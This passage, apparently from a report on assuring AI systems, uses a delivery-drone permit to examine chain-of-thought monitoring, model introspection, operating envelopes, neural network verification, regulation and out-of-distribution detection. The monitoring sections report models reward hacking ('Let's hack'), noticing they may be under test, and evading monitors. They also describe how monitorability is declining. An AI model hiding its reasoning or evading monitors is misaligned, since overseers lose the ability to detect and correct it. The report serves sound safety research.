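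The conditions were favourable. Without special prompting, the models often ignored the clues, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85 per cent of the time. METR therefore wrote a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, which may also have made them mention the clues more often. METR reports that the results held despite modest attempts to get the models to obscure their reasoning.

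### Why the text is informative, and what could end that

A monitor is an automated system that reads chains of thought and flags suspicious ones. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), give two reasons why one might work. The first is that models cannot do some tasks without writing down intermediate results (necessity). The second is that models tend to write down their reasoning even when they don't need to (propensity). Necessity is the firmer basis, since the tendency to write reasoning down can change.

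Training also affects what a chain of thought reveals. When developers reward a model only for its final answer, they put no direct pressure on the chain of thought to look acceptable, so it can contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task. Reading chains of thought has also helped evaluators notice when a model inferred that it might be in a test.

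They list several developments that could spoil this:

- More training that rewards only outcomes could let the text drift away from readable English.
- Developers could reward chains of thought for looking good, which would teach models to write acceptable reasoning whatever they then do.
- Pressure on the final answers could spread to the chain of thought, because the same parts of the model produce both.
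- New designs could let models do long reasoning internally.

They also acknowledge that necessity guarantees less than it may appear to. A model has to write out some of its reasoning, but the text might not include the incriminating part, and some dangerous actions need hardly any reasoning.

In the autumn of 2025, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that several leading models still did well on two measures: whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. They warned that the scores described ordinary behaviour and could not replace tests with models that were trying to evade a monitor.

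### The case against calling it explanation

Barez and colleagues say that a chain of thought is not the kind of explanation that high-stakes uses require. They think a faithful chain of thought must be logically sound, contain steps that cause the answer, and disclose every relevant cause. A step counts as a cause only if replacing it with its opposite would change the answer.

Current models often fail these conditions. In one case a model wrote that the long side of a triangle was 16 when it should have been 13, then used 13 in the next step without comment. The written steps do not lead to the model's answer, so the model must have corrected the error outside them.

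Researchers nonetheless often treat such text as evidence of how the model works. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and found that 244 described them as a way of making models interpretable, including 17 of the 27 papers on autonomous systems. They describe a hypothetical self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies them as a static sign, while its chain of thought reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the chain of thought would look for the wrong fault.

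Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of neural networks, co-authored both this paper and that of Korbak and colleagues. Korbak and colleagues agree that chains of thought are incomplete, and recommend them as one layer of protection among several. An incomplete chain of thought is a poor explanation of a model's decisions, but it can still reveal some misbehaviour. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much people will trust such text, and Barez and colleagues have some reason to expect that they will trust it too much.

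### Whether models can observe themselves

If a chain of thought leaves something out, the official might ask the model about it directly. But a model trained on many human descriptions of thinking can produce a convincing one without observing its own processing. To tell whether an answer is based on such observation, researchers need to know what is going on inside the model before they ask.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes in full Anthropic's 2025 experiments, which tested a model's reports about its internal activity by planting a known concept there. Lindsey recorded the model's activity when asked to talk about a certain word, and subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern for that concept. He then added the pattern to the model's activity, told the model that someone might have injected a thought, and asked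 whether it detected one. He counted a success only if the model reported an injected thought, identified it correctly and did so before writing the word itself.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials, and only with the injection at the best strength and in the best layer. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one, so its rate of false claims was probably below 3 per cent. The same injections did not make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. In one failed trial, he injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but mentioned that the ocean was calm.

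Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The model's report of its internal state must be accurate. The report must depend on that state, so that a different state would produce a different report. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output. And the model must have represented the state to itself before reporting it. A model that correctly describes itself as a transformer meets the first condition but perhaps not the second, since it may be repeating what it learned in training. Lindsey found only indirect evidence for the fourth.

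Another experiment shows how such reports can go wrong. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's answer where it made no sense, and the model described the word as an accident. When he had also planted the concept of bread in the model's earlier activity, the model described the word as intended, like the people who defended photographs they had not chosen. The model's report depended on its internal activity, which Lindsey had altered.

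The model missed four out of five planted concepts, so a model's denial is very little evidence that a concept is absent, though a positive report is worth investigating. Lindsey adds that much of the detail in the successful reports may be made up, and that injections are unlike anything that happens in ordinary use.

#### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal representations that a model can report. Working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they estimated how a small change in the model's internal activity would alter its tendency to write each word in its vocabulary, either immediately or later. Averaging these effects over 1,000 texts gave them a pattern of activity for each word.

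They then split the model's representation of a concept into the part that a few of these patterns could reproduce and the remainder. The reproducible part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the representation's variance, but it controlled almost everything the model reported. In one test, they told the model to think of something, such as a sport, and internally swapped its choice for another before the model named it.

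| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| The word patterns themselves | 88% |
| The part of the concept that word patterns reproduce | 59% |
| The remainder, at the same strength | 5% |

A model can also use information without having it available to report. When the researchers asked for the next word of a passage set in the past, the model chose a suitable tense, but "past" did not appear among the words it was ready to use. "Past" did appear when they asked when the events had taken place.

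The figure of 6 to 7 per cent is a share of variance, which measures the size of the activity and not its importance, so it doesn't mean that a model can explain only a fifteenth of its decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities when researchers suppressed this part of its activity. Deliberate reasoning seems to depend heavily on what a model can report, while grammar and simple recall mostly do not. The method is approximate and handles only concepts that correspond to a single token.

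This suggests that the drone's model may report some parts of its reasoning more accurately than others. It might be able to report that it had weighed the wind against the delay, but not what made it interpret a vague message from the camera software as harmless.

### Monitoring is getting harder

AISI defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system, and most recent evidence suggests that it is declining. One measure is how well a model can control its chain of thought when instructed to. Developers want this ability to be weak, because a model that can shape its reasoning text can also shape what a monitor reads. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that this ability was weak across leading models.

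Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for how often its models followed instructions to modify their reasoning, which rose with each newer model. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking did so in 1.7 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, in 60.9 per cent.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its chain of thought is less likely to include incriminating information, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors in tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from adversarial tests like these, and that it has seen no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many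 flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

The lower number of flags could be due to better behaviour or worse detection, and declining monitorability makes the two harder to tell apart. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

A model's architecture may add to the problem. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which send information through the same layers several times. A stack of layers that can do 50 steps in one pass could finish a 200-step calculation in four passes without writing anything down. The experts Fortune interviewed feared that other companies would take the technique further, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

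OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that better basic training and some design changes improve what models can do without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase models' control over that reasoning. These two abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported from AISI's own pre-release testing that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

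Giving a monitor more text does not always help it detect violations. Exame describes a simulated security test by AISI in which one OpenAI model checked records of violations by another. The monitor missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI did not explain why or give the number of records, and other studies have found cases in which the reasoning helped. Still, the monitor may have dropped correct suspicions after reading a plausible rationale, as Barez and colleagues feared people would.

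### Claims that a safety case can rest on this text

A chain of thought is most useful when it reveals a problem. If the drone's model writes that it will land despite a warning because the parcel is late, the official can have the developer change the deadline and see whether the decision changes. She can do this without knowing whether the late parcel was the whole reason. A safety case can provide good support for the claim that the developer reads chains of thought, investigates the problems they reveal and corrects the faults.

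Claims about what a model is not doing need much more evidence. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes that developers establish that a model could not cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought, and that they either keep that text monitorable or train another model to translate it. Developers would also need to measure how often the monitor misses harmful plans in the text. If a monitor catches 99 per cent of written plans to do harm, but the model makes one such plan in ten without writing it down, the monitor catches only about 89 per cent of all the plans. Even a perfect monitor would catch only 90 per cent.

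The argument therefore works best for harms that take long planning, such as an agent working out over many hours how to disable its own safeguards, and is weakest for quick judgements. A system can decide that a shape behind the washing is a post without any written reasoning, so a chain of thought that shows no problems gives the official almost no assurance about the mistake she fears most in a garden.

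No experiment so far supports the claim that a model states all of its reasons for a decision, whether it writes them before or after deciding. Evidence that a model's reasoning can be monitored also goes out of date quickly. A developer who based a safety case on how little GPT-5.5 Thinking could control its chain of thought would have needed a new argument by the time of GPT-6 Astra.

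## How the limits of predictable behaviour are defined and verified

The official could write a permit for Drone Y, even though it never explained anything, because she knew what it would do under stated conditions. A real developer would have to define those conditions exactly and then show that the drone behaves as claimed whenever they hold.

### Conditions and a property

Let E be a set of conditions and G a property of the system's behaviour. An operating envelope is the claim that G holds whenever E does. It can take either of two forms:

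- G holds in every situation that belongs to E.
- Given E, G holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number such as one in 100,000.

For drone Y, E is the set of conditions in its permit, which are daylight, open and level ground, and light wind. G is the rule that the drone must stay five metres from people.

If G holds in every situation in E, it also holds in every part of E, so the official can apply the claim to calm mornings or small gardens without checking again. She can't do this with a probability. Suppose the drone breaks the rule in at most one landing in 100,000, and one landing in 100 is beside a paddling pool. The failure rate beside paddling pools could then be as high as one in 1,000, and the overall claim would still be true. A change in the mix of gardens could also make the overall figure false, as with the washing lines in the trials, even if every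 landing stayed within E.

An accurate envelope can still describe dangerous behaviour, as with a drone that always lands on whatever is below it. Changing the operating conditions sometimes makes such behaviour tolerable. A freight train at full speed will predictably kill anyone standing in front of it, so railways keep people off the track with fences, bridges and barriers. Unpredictable behaviour may also be safe, as with a toy robot that wanders at random.

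For systems that act repeatedly, Rueß and Burton state the safety claim as an invariant. Their example is an automatic emergency brake, EB. If S is the set of states known to be safe, engineers have to verify that EB(S) ⊆ S, meaning that whenever the brake acts on a car in a safe state, the car remains in a safe state. If every action the car can take has this property, a car that starts in S stays in S however many actions it takes, because each action begins in the state where the last one ended. Engineers therefore do not have to examine every possible journey.

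### Why aircraft limits are easier to find

An aircraft's flight envelope is the set of speeds, altitudes and load factors at which it can fly without stalling or breaking. The load factor is lift divided by weight, which in a level turn banked at an angle φ equals 1/cos φ. The stalling speed rises with the square root of the load factor, so an aircraft that stalls at 50 knots in straight and level flight stalls at about 71 knots in a level turn banked at 60 degrees, where the load factor is 2.

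The formula also covers bank angles that nobody tested in flight. A steeper turn or a heavier load always raises the stalling speed, so one test can cover the whole range. If the aircraft doesn't stall at 75 knots in the worst case, a 60-degree turn with a full load, it won't stall at that speed in a gentler turn or with a lighter load.

Much of the drone's behaviour is like this, including how well it holds its position in wind and how far it can carry a given weight. The camera is more difficult. A colour picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels consists of about 6.2 million numbers, and it has no worst corner, because no pixel consistently becomes more dangerous as it gets brighter. Engineers also cannot safely infer what happens between two tested pictures because, as Rueß and Burton note, changing a single pixel can cause a neural network to give a wrong output.

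### An operational design domain for the drone

The operational design domain (ODD) is the conditions half of an envelope. For road vehicles it usually covers the types of road, the area, the speed, the weather and the time of day. A short one for the drone might be:

- Place: private gardens in one mapped suburb, with open, level ground and no overhead wires.
- Light: from one hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset.
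- Weather: wind below eight metres per second, and no rain, snow or fog.
- Load: parcels under two kilograms.
- Battery: at least 30 per cent charged on arrival.
- Supervision: a dispatcher who answers within ten seconds.

Suppose a shower ends ten minutes before a delivery, and every condition on the list holds. But the patio is still wet, the sun is fairly low, and light reflected off the paving washes out a third of the camera's picture. A man in a pale shirt is kneeling over a flower bed, and the drone comes down two metres from him. E held and G did not, so the claim was false, although a summer of trials in dry weather might never have revealed it.

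The developer could add "dry ground" to the list, which would deal with showers but not with a pond, a greenhouse roof or a sheet of foil over some seedlings. A condition on the picture itself, such as no more than 2 per cent of the pixels being at full brightness, would cover all of these, but not a cobweb across the lens.

A learned component therefore needs its own limits, in addition to those of the machine that carries it. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), developers of AI for aircraft have to define an ODD for the machine-learning part. For the drone, the developer would have to translate "no fog" into something like a minimum contrast in the picture, and show that the two limits match. The 2025 preprint, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, says that developers get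 no further guidance on how to define such domains, and proposes a method.

### Building and testing to a limit

The simplest way to make G true is to design the machine so that it cannot violate G. A governor between the drone's software and its motors could keep the descent below one metre per second. A six-kilogram drone would then land with at most 3 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 75 joules at five metres per second. While the governor and motors work, this limit holds regardless of the network's output, so the engineers can prove it without defining a person. This property is weaker than the one the official wanted, because the drone could still land on somebody, and its blades would need guards.

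Structured testing establishes other limits. The drone's ODD contains five numerical limits, on light, wind, load, battery and response time, which combine to give 32 corners. Testers can fly at each corner, for example with the heaviest parcel in the strongest permitted wind on the lowest permitted battery. They should also test past the limits to find where the drone's behaviour first fails. A wind limit of 8 metres per second leaves a comfortable margin if the drone holds its position until the wind reaches 12, but is too high if the drone starts to drift at 8.5.

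For conditions that have no corners, such as the contents of a picture, testers can sample instead, but the 3/n rule then gives only a value for δ. They need a proof to show that G holds in every situation in E.

### Proving a property of a small network

Verification software proves such claims by working out which outputs a network can produce from a given range of inputs. A network small enough to check by hand illustrates how. It has two inputs, a movement score m and a warmth score w, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons. Each neuron combines its inputs and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation that engineers call ReLU:

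h₁ = max(0, m + w)

h₂ = max(0, m − w)

caution = h₁ − h₂

The drone lands only if the caution score is below 0.3. The developer claims that it never lands on anything with a warmth score of 0.4 or more. E is therefore any m from 0 to 1 with any w from 0.4 to 1, and G is a caution score of at least 0.3. A verifier could try three methods, each more precise than the one before:

1. Follow the ranges. The sum m + w lies between 0.4 and 2, and so does h₁. The difference m − w lies between −1 and 0.6, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.6. The caution score cannot be lower than 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. This is true, but too weak to prove the claim, because it combines the smallest h₁, which needs an object that is still, with the largest h₂, which needs one that is moving.
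2. Keep track of m and w with straight lines. Over this range, h₂ is never more than 0.375(m − w + 1). The caution score is therefore at least 0.625m + 1.375w − 0.375, which is smallest when m = 0 and w = 0.4. That gives 0.175, which is better but still below 0.3.
3. Split the problem at the bend in h₂. If m is no greater than w, h₂ is zero and the caution score is m + w, which is at least 0.4. If m is greater than w, the score is (m + w) − (m − w) = 2w, which is at least 0.8. The score is therefore never below 0.4, and the claim is true.

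If the developer had claimed a minimum of 0.5, the same search would have found a counterexample, since m = 0 and w = 0.4 give 0.4.

The proof covers infinitely many pairs of scores, which testing could not do, but it does not show that every person will produce scores in E. Someone asleep under a wet towel might have a movement score of 0 and a warmth score of 0.2, which is outside E. The network would then give a caution score of 0.2 and allow a landing on her without contradicting the proof.

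Splitting also takes a lot of computation in larger networks. Each neuron that might be on either side of its bend doubles the number of cases, so 300 such neurons would produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Practical tools use the bounds that are quicker to compute to determine which side most neurons are on and to rule out whole groups of cases, and they split only where they must.

### One property of a collision-avoidance system

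The best-known such proof concerns ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. One version uses 45 neural networks with 300 neurons each. Each network receives the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five possible advisories, "clear of conflict" and four kinds of turn, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

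Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks. One of them covers an aircraft that is coming straight at the drone:

- E: the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about 3.5 degrees of dead ahead, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. The drone is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the other aircraft at 960 or more.
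- G: "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score, so the network advises a turn.

To prove this, the software searched for an exception, meaning five input numbers that satisfied the conditions in E and for which the network's equations gave "clear of conflict" the lowest score. It began by ignoring most of the bends in the neurons and split a neuron into cases only when necessary. It proved that no exception exists for any of the 42 networks on which Katz and colleagues tested this property.

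This result is stronger than any number of simulated flights could provide, but the property is modest. At those speeds the aircraft close the gap in less than a second, so a warning would be rather late unless they were at different heights. A network that advised a turn in the wrong direction would also satisfy the property. The official would need many such properties, and someone would have to argue that together they amount to avoiding collisions.

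### What verification tools attempt now

The same ACAS Xu networks are still used as a benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent contest between verification tools. The ACAS Xu problems originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The organisers now allow 116 seconds for each of 186 problems. Eleven teams entered, up from the eight reported a year earlier in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

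The 3,618 problems in the 2026 contest involve networks with between about 100 and 138 million parameters, the numbers a network adjusts during training.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a four-rotor aircraft | 275 | 6 | The aircraft settles and stays within a region |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advisory suits a range of encounters |
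| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label survives any change of up to 1/255 in every pixel value |
| Estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | The estimate stays in an expected range, or moves in the right direction |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label survives changes to one pixel, several or all of them |

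These are the problems the organisers set. A tool that runs out of time scores nothing, so including a large network in the contest does not mean anyone can prove much about it. VGG-16 accounts for only 18 of the problems.

The four-rotor controller is the closest to the delivery drone. The tools have to show that a quantity resembling energy keeps falling while the aircraft is inside a certain region, so that the aircraft cannot leave that region. This has the same form as Rueß and Burton's invariant. But the problem's equations of flight come from another small neural network, which Ladner and colleagues describe as trained to approximate how such an aircraft moves in two dimensions. A proof would apply to a real drone only to the extent that this network matches how the drone moves.

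Proving that small changes to an input will not change its label does not show that the label is correct. The two vision transformers were made unusually small so that verification tools could handle them, and they classify only about 60 and 62 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly.

Verification tools can themselves be wrong. The contest awards ten points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and it includes problems with hidden counterexamples to catch tools that wrongly report a proof. An AI coding assistant did most of the work on vibecheck, the tool that came second, over two months, which is a good reason to include such problems. Rounding can also cause errors that are harder to detect. A verifier usually assumes exact arithmetic, while a real chip rounds its results, so a network very close to a limit may exceed it on one computer but not on another. Earlier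 contests tolerated small violations, so in principle a proof of a claim and a counterexample to it could both count as correct. The organisers have tightened that rule but acknowledge that borderline cases remain. An official who relied on a proof would therefore want the developer to leave a margin, and to check the result with a second tool.

### Conditions that nobody listed

A proof is only as useful as E, and critics of envelopes doubt that anyone can write E down. The wet patio is one example of the difficulty. Rueß and Burton use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they specify. They think such gaps are inevitable when nobody can fully describe the conditions a system works in.

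Rueß and Burton instead propose reducing uncertainty to an acceptable level, much as safety engineers already reduce risk to a level that is as low as reasonably practicable. In practice, the software would attach a confidence level to each object it detects, engineers would match the network's tolerances to those of the other components, and the whole system would have to cope with surroundings its designers did not foresee. For the drone, this might mean adding a heat sensor, which is much less affected than a camera by reflections off wet paving, and letting the drone descend only when both sensors find the ground clear. This would help even if the developer had not thought of glare in advance.

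The reply is sensible, though Rueß and Burton call their account sketchy and partly speculative, and the official still needs to know how much uncertainty remains. She can estimate this roughly with a formula by the statisticians Good and Turing. Suppose testers record every unusual condition they notice in 10,000 trial landings, and 12 kinds of condition occur exactly once. The chance that the next landing involves a new kind is then about 12 in 10,000. If the drone makes 10,000 deliveries a day in similar gardens, it would initially meet about a dozen new conditions daily. Most would be harmless. But the estimate covers only conditions that the testers noticed, and they might well have overlooked the glare.

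### Properties that nobody can define

G can be as hard to write down as E. For example, to prove that a system recognises every pedestrian, someone would have to define the set of all pictures that contain a pedestrian, and neural networks are used for this task largely because that definition is so hard to write.

Researchers instead prove narrower claims. One contest problem uses a simplified object detector that takes pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. The competing tools have to prove that, after small changes to the pixels of a particular picture, the detector will still find the object it found in the original. The proof covers an enormous number of pictures, but they all look almost exactly like the original. A proof for a picture of a woman standing on a lawn does not cover a picture of the same woman sitting down.

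Another approach uses a second network to define the pictures. This network takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. The original network then estimates the distance from the picture. Joined together, the two networks have only five inputs, so a tool can try to prove that the estimate stays close to the true distance over a whole range of distances and surroundings. This is much nearer to what the official wants, but the proof covers only pictures that the drawing network can produce. If nobody trained that network on pictures with washing lines, the proof will not cover them.

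Developers can also avoid the problem by choosing a property they can define, such as the limit the governor places on the drone's descent speed. That is often the better choice, provided they report only what they have proved. A proof that the drone never touches the ground faster than one metre per second should not be reported to the official as proof that the drone is safe around people.

### Limits that exclude most of the work

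Each new condition makes an envelope easier to defend but less useful. Suppose 60 per cent of orders arrive in daylight, 75 per cent when the wind is light enough and 80 per cent when the ground is dry, and half go to level gardens. If these conditions are independent, the drone can make only 18 per cent of the deliveries (0.6 × 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.5). The company may then ask for wider limits long before it has the evidence to support them.

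Staying in easy conditions may also make a system look safer than it is. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that a company must therefore compare its vehicle with human drivers in the same conditions. They report that deaths per mile in Pennsylvania are about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A self-driving car that stayed on the safest type could therefore be four times as deadly as the human drivers around it and still have a lower death rate than people on the most dangerous type. On this view, narrow limits are acceptable as long as the company doesn't attribute the safety of easy conditions to its vehicle. The drone's record in calm daylight should likewise be compared with couriers' record in the same conditions.

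Koopman and Widen also argue that a good average is not enough. In one of their hypothetical cases, self-driving cars halve road deaths, but everyone they kill is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, the cars cut pedestrian deaths by 90 per cent, but every remaining death is caused by a car rolling through a stop sign. Koopman and Widen want a vehicle to meet several requirements, including no added risk for vulnerable groups and no behaviour that would count as negligent in a human driver. For the envelope, this means that G has to be a list of properties, and the official needs a failure rate for landings beside paddling pools as well as one for landings in general.

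Their paper also points out that a power cut that puts out the traffic lights, or an overloaded phone network, can take hundreds of vehicles in a fleet outside their intended conditions at once. If the wind over a town rises past eight metres per second while 200 drones are in the air, all 200 leave the envelope within minutes of each other. The permit therefore has to cover what the drones do after they leave it.

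### What the rules require

#### Aviation

In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for both bases of assurance, explaining decisions and bounding behaviour. Its framework includes explainability, the operational design domain and "learning assurance", which concerns how developers train and check a model and so falls outside both bases.

EASA has begun to turn this approach into formal rules. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates the first proposal to 10 November 2025. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA drew up in response to the EU AI Act. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. The 2025 specifications are only proposals, so developers cannot yet treat them as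 settled requirements.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents airline pilots, as saying that "black box" systems are unsuitable where people must be able to examine how an output was produced. Even proof that a system stays within its envelope would not satisfy that demand by itself.

#### Driving

The United Nations forum that sets vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It requires manufacturers to set up a safety management system and present a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, lists it as number 185, with cars, buses and lorries among the vehicles covered. GlobalAutoRegs also records that in March, when the forum was considering the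 drafts, the Japanese co-chair of the working group said they relied more on manufacturers' safety documents and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks.

The forum adopted a parallel set of rules at the same session. The proposal for these rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, as well as reporting after release. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed both sets of rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them the beginning of a framework and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

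A safety case suits a system whose operating conditions nobody can list completely, because the manufacturer can revise the case when something unexpected happens, whereas changing a fixed test would require new regulations. But it also leaves much to the judgement of the authority that reads it, because an argument is harder to check than a pass mark.

UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation UL, similarly defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the set of environments and situations in which the product is to operate, and requires a safety case. The current third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added self-driving lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

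UL covers lightweight unmanned aircraft, so the drone's developer could use it. However, the standard assumes that no human supervises normal operation, so a safety case written to it could not rely on the dispatcher to stop a bad landing. The developer would have to remove the last condition from the drone's ODD.

#### Weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets policy on autonomous weapons by placing limits on their behaviour. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt, and must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If a developer or the weapon's own learning changes how the weapon operates, testers must evaluate it again. The Directive also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, and training that teaches them what the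 weapon can and cannot do, but it does not require the weapon to explain each choice of target.

The 2023 text may not be the final version. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the Directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September. One stated aim is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat who wrote to the Pentagon about it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians. Yearly reviews could keep the rules current with the technology, but shorter testing would leave commanders with operating limits that nobody had properly checked.

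Under the 2023 text, a weapon that cannot stay within its commander's limits must break off the attack or request operator input before continuing. It can do so only if an onboard system detects that it can no longer stay within those limits.

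## How a system can detect that it has left its limits

Drone Y's permit does not protect anyone if the wind exceeds eight metres per second and nothing on board detects it. A runtime monitor has to raise the alarm while there is still time to act.

### Conditions, inputs and outputs

People often confuse three ways a system can go wrong, though each can happen without the others. The system may be working outside the conditions listed in its operational design domain. It may have received an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those its developer used to train and test it. Or it may have produced a wrong output.

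| In the garden | Outside the listed conditions? | Unlike the training pictures? | Wrong output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wind reaches nine metres per second over an empty lawn, and the software reports the lawn empty | Yes | No | No |
| There is a trampoline, which no training picture contained, and the software correctly reports that nobody is there | No | Yes | No |
| A woman is kneeling in the shade, as people do in hundreds of training pictures, and the software misses her | No | No | Yes |

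The kneeling woman is in the most danger, and a monitor that checked only the weather and how unfamiliar the picture was would not help her.

Listed conditions are the easiest to check, because many need only a sensor and a threshold. The threshold has to be stricter than the limit. If the limit is eight metres per second, the wind gauge can be wrong by half a metre per second, and the wind can rise by one metre per second during a 20-second descent, the monitor has to block the descent at a reading of 6.5 metres per second. A condition such as "no fog" is harder to check, because the drone has to detect fog with the same camera that the fog affects.

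### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

Most detectors of out-of-distribution inputs give each input a score and reject it if the score passes a threshold. Some base the score on the classifier's confidence, and reject an input if no known label gets a high probability. Others base it on how far the network's internal features for the input are from those for the training data, and reject the input if the distance is large.

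*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) objects that neither score measures whether the input is unfamiliar. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the aeroplane has a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. It may also be uncertain about a blurred image of a cat, even though it was trained on cats.

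Distance between features has a related weakness, since a network may not learn features that its task doesn't require. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a detector based on distance scored 0.537 on AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Similarly, if the drone's network learned to tell people from garden furniture, it might not have learned features that distinguish a person from a scarecrow, in which case no distance threshold could reliably separate the two.

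Li and colleagues think that larger models and cleverer scores do not fix this mismatch, though they accept that the methods sometimes do reasonably well on standard tests. Their objection therefore shows why a detector can fail, but finding out how often it fails still requires measurement.

### When detection cannot be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that, in general, adding more training pictures is not guaranteed to eventually produce a reliable detector. They call detection learnable if some algorithm that sees only familiar examples gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data in a stated class.

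This is impossible if familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. Suppose a white sheet fills the camera's view in 10 per cent of ordinary gardens and 50 per cent of unfamiliar ones, and all other pictures are easy to sort. Let α be the share of deliveries that go to unfamiliar gardens. A detector that accepts the sheet as familiar makes errors in 0.5α of all deliveries, and one that rejects it makes errors in 0.1(1 − α). Accepting is better if α is below one sixth, and rejecting is better if it is above. But every training picture comes from an ordinary garden, so adding more of them would give no information about α. Whichever rule the algorithm chooses, the other could be much better.

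Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be unlearnable even when the two groups don't overlap. However many pictures the developer collects, there are unseen ones in between that may belong to either group. For detectors based on ordinary fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible pictures from the drone's camera is finite, but it has about 15 million digits, so its being finite helps little in practice.

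They also show that detection can be learnable when the unfamiliar pictures clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Their extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar limits for AUROC, so the problem remains even without a fixed threshold.

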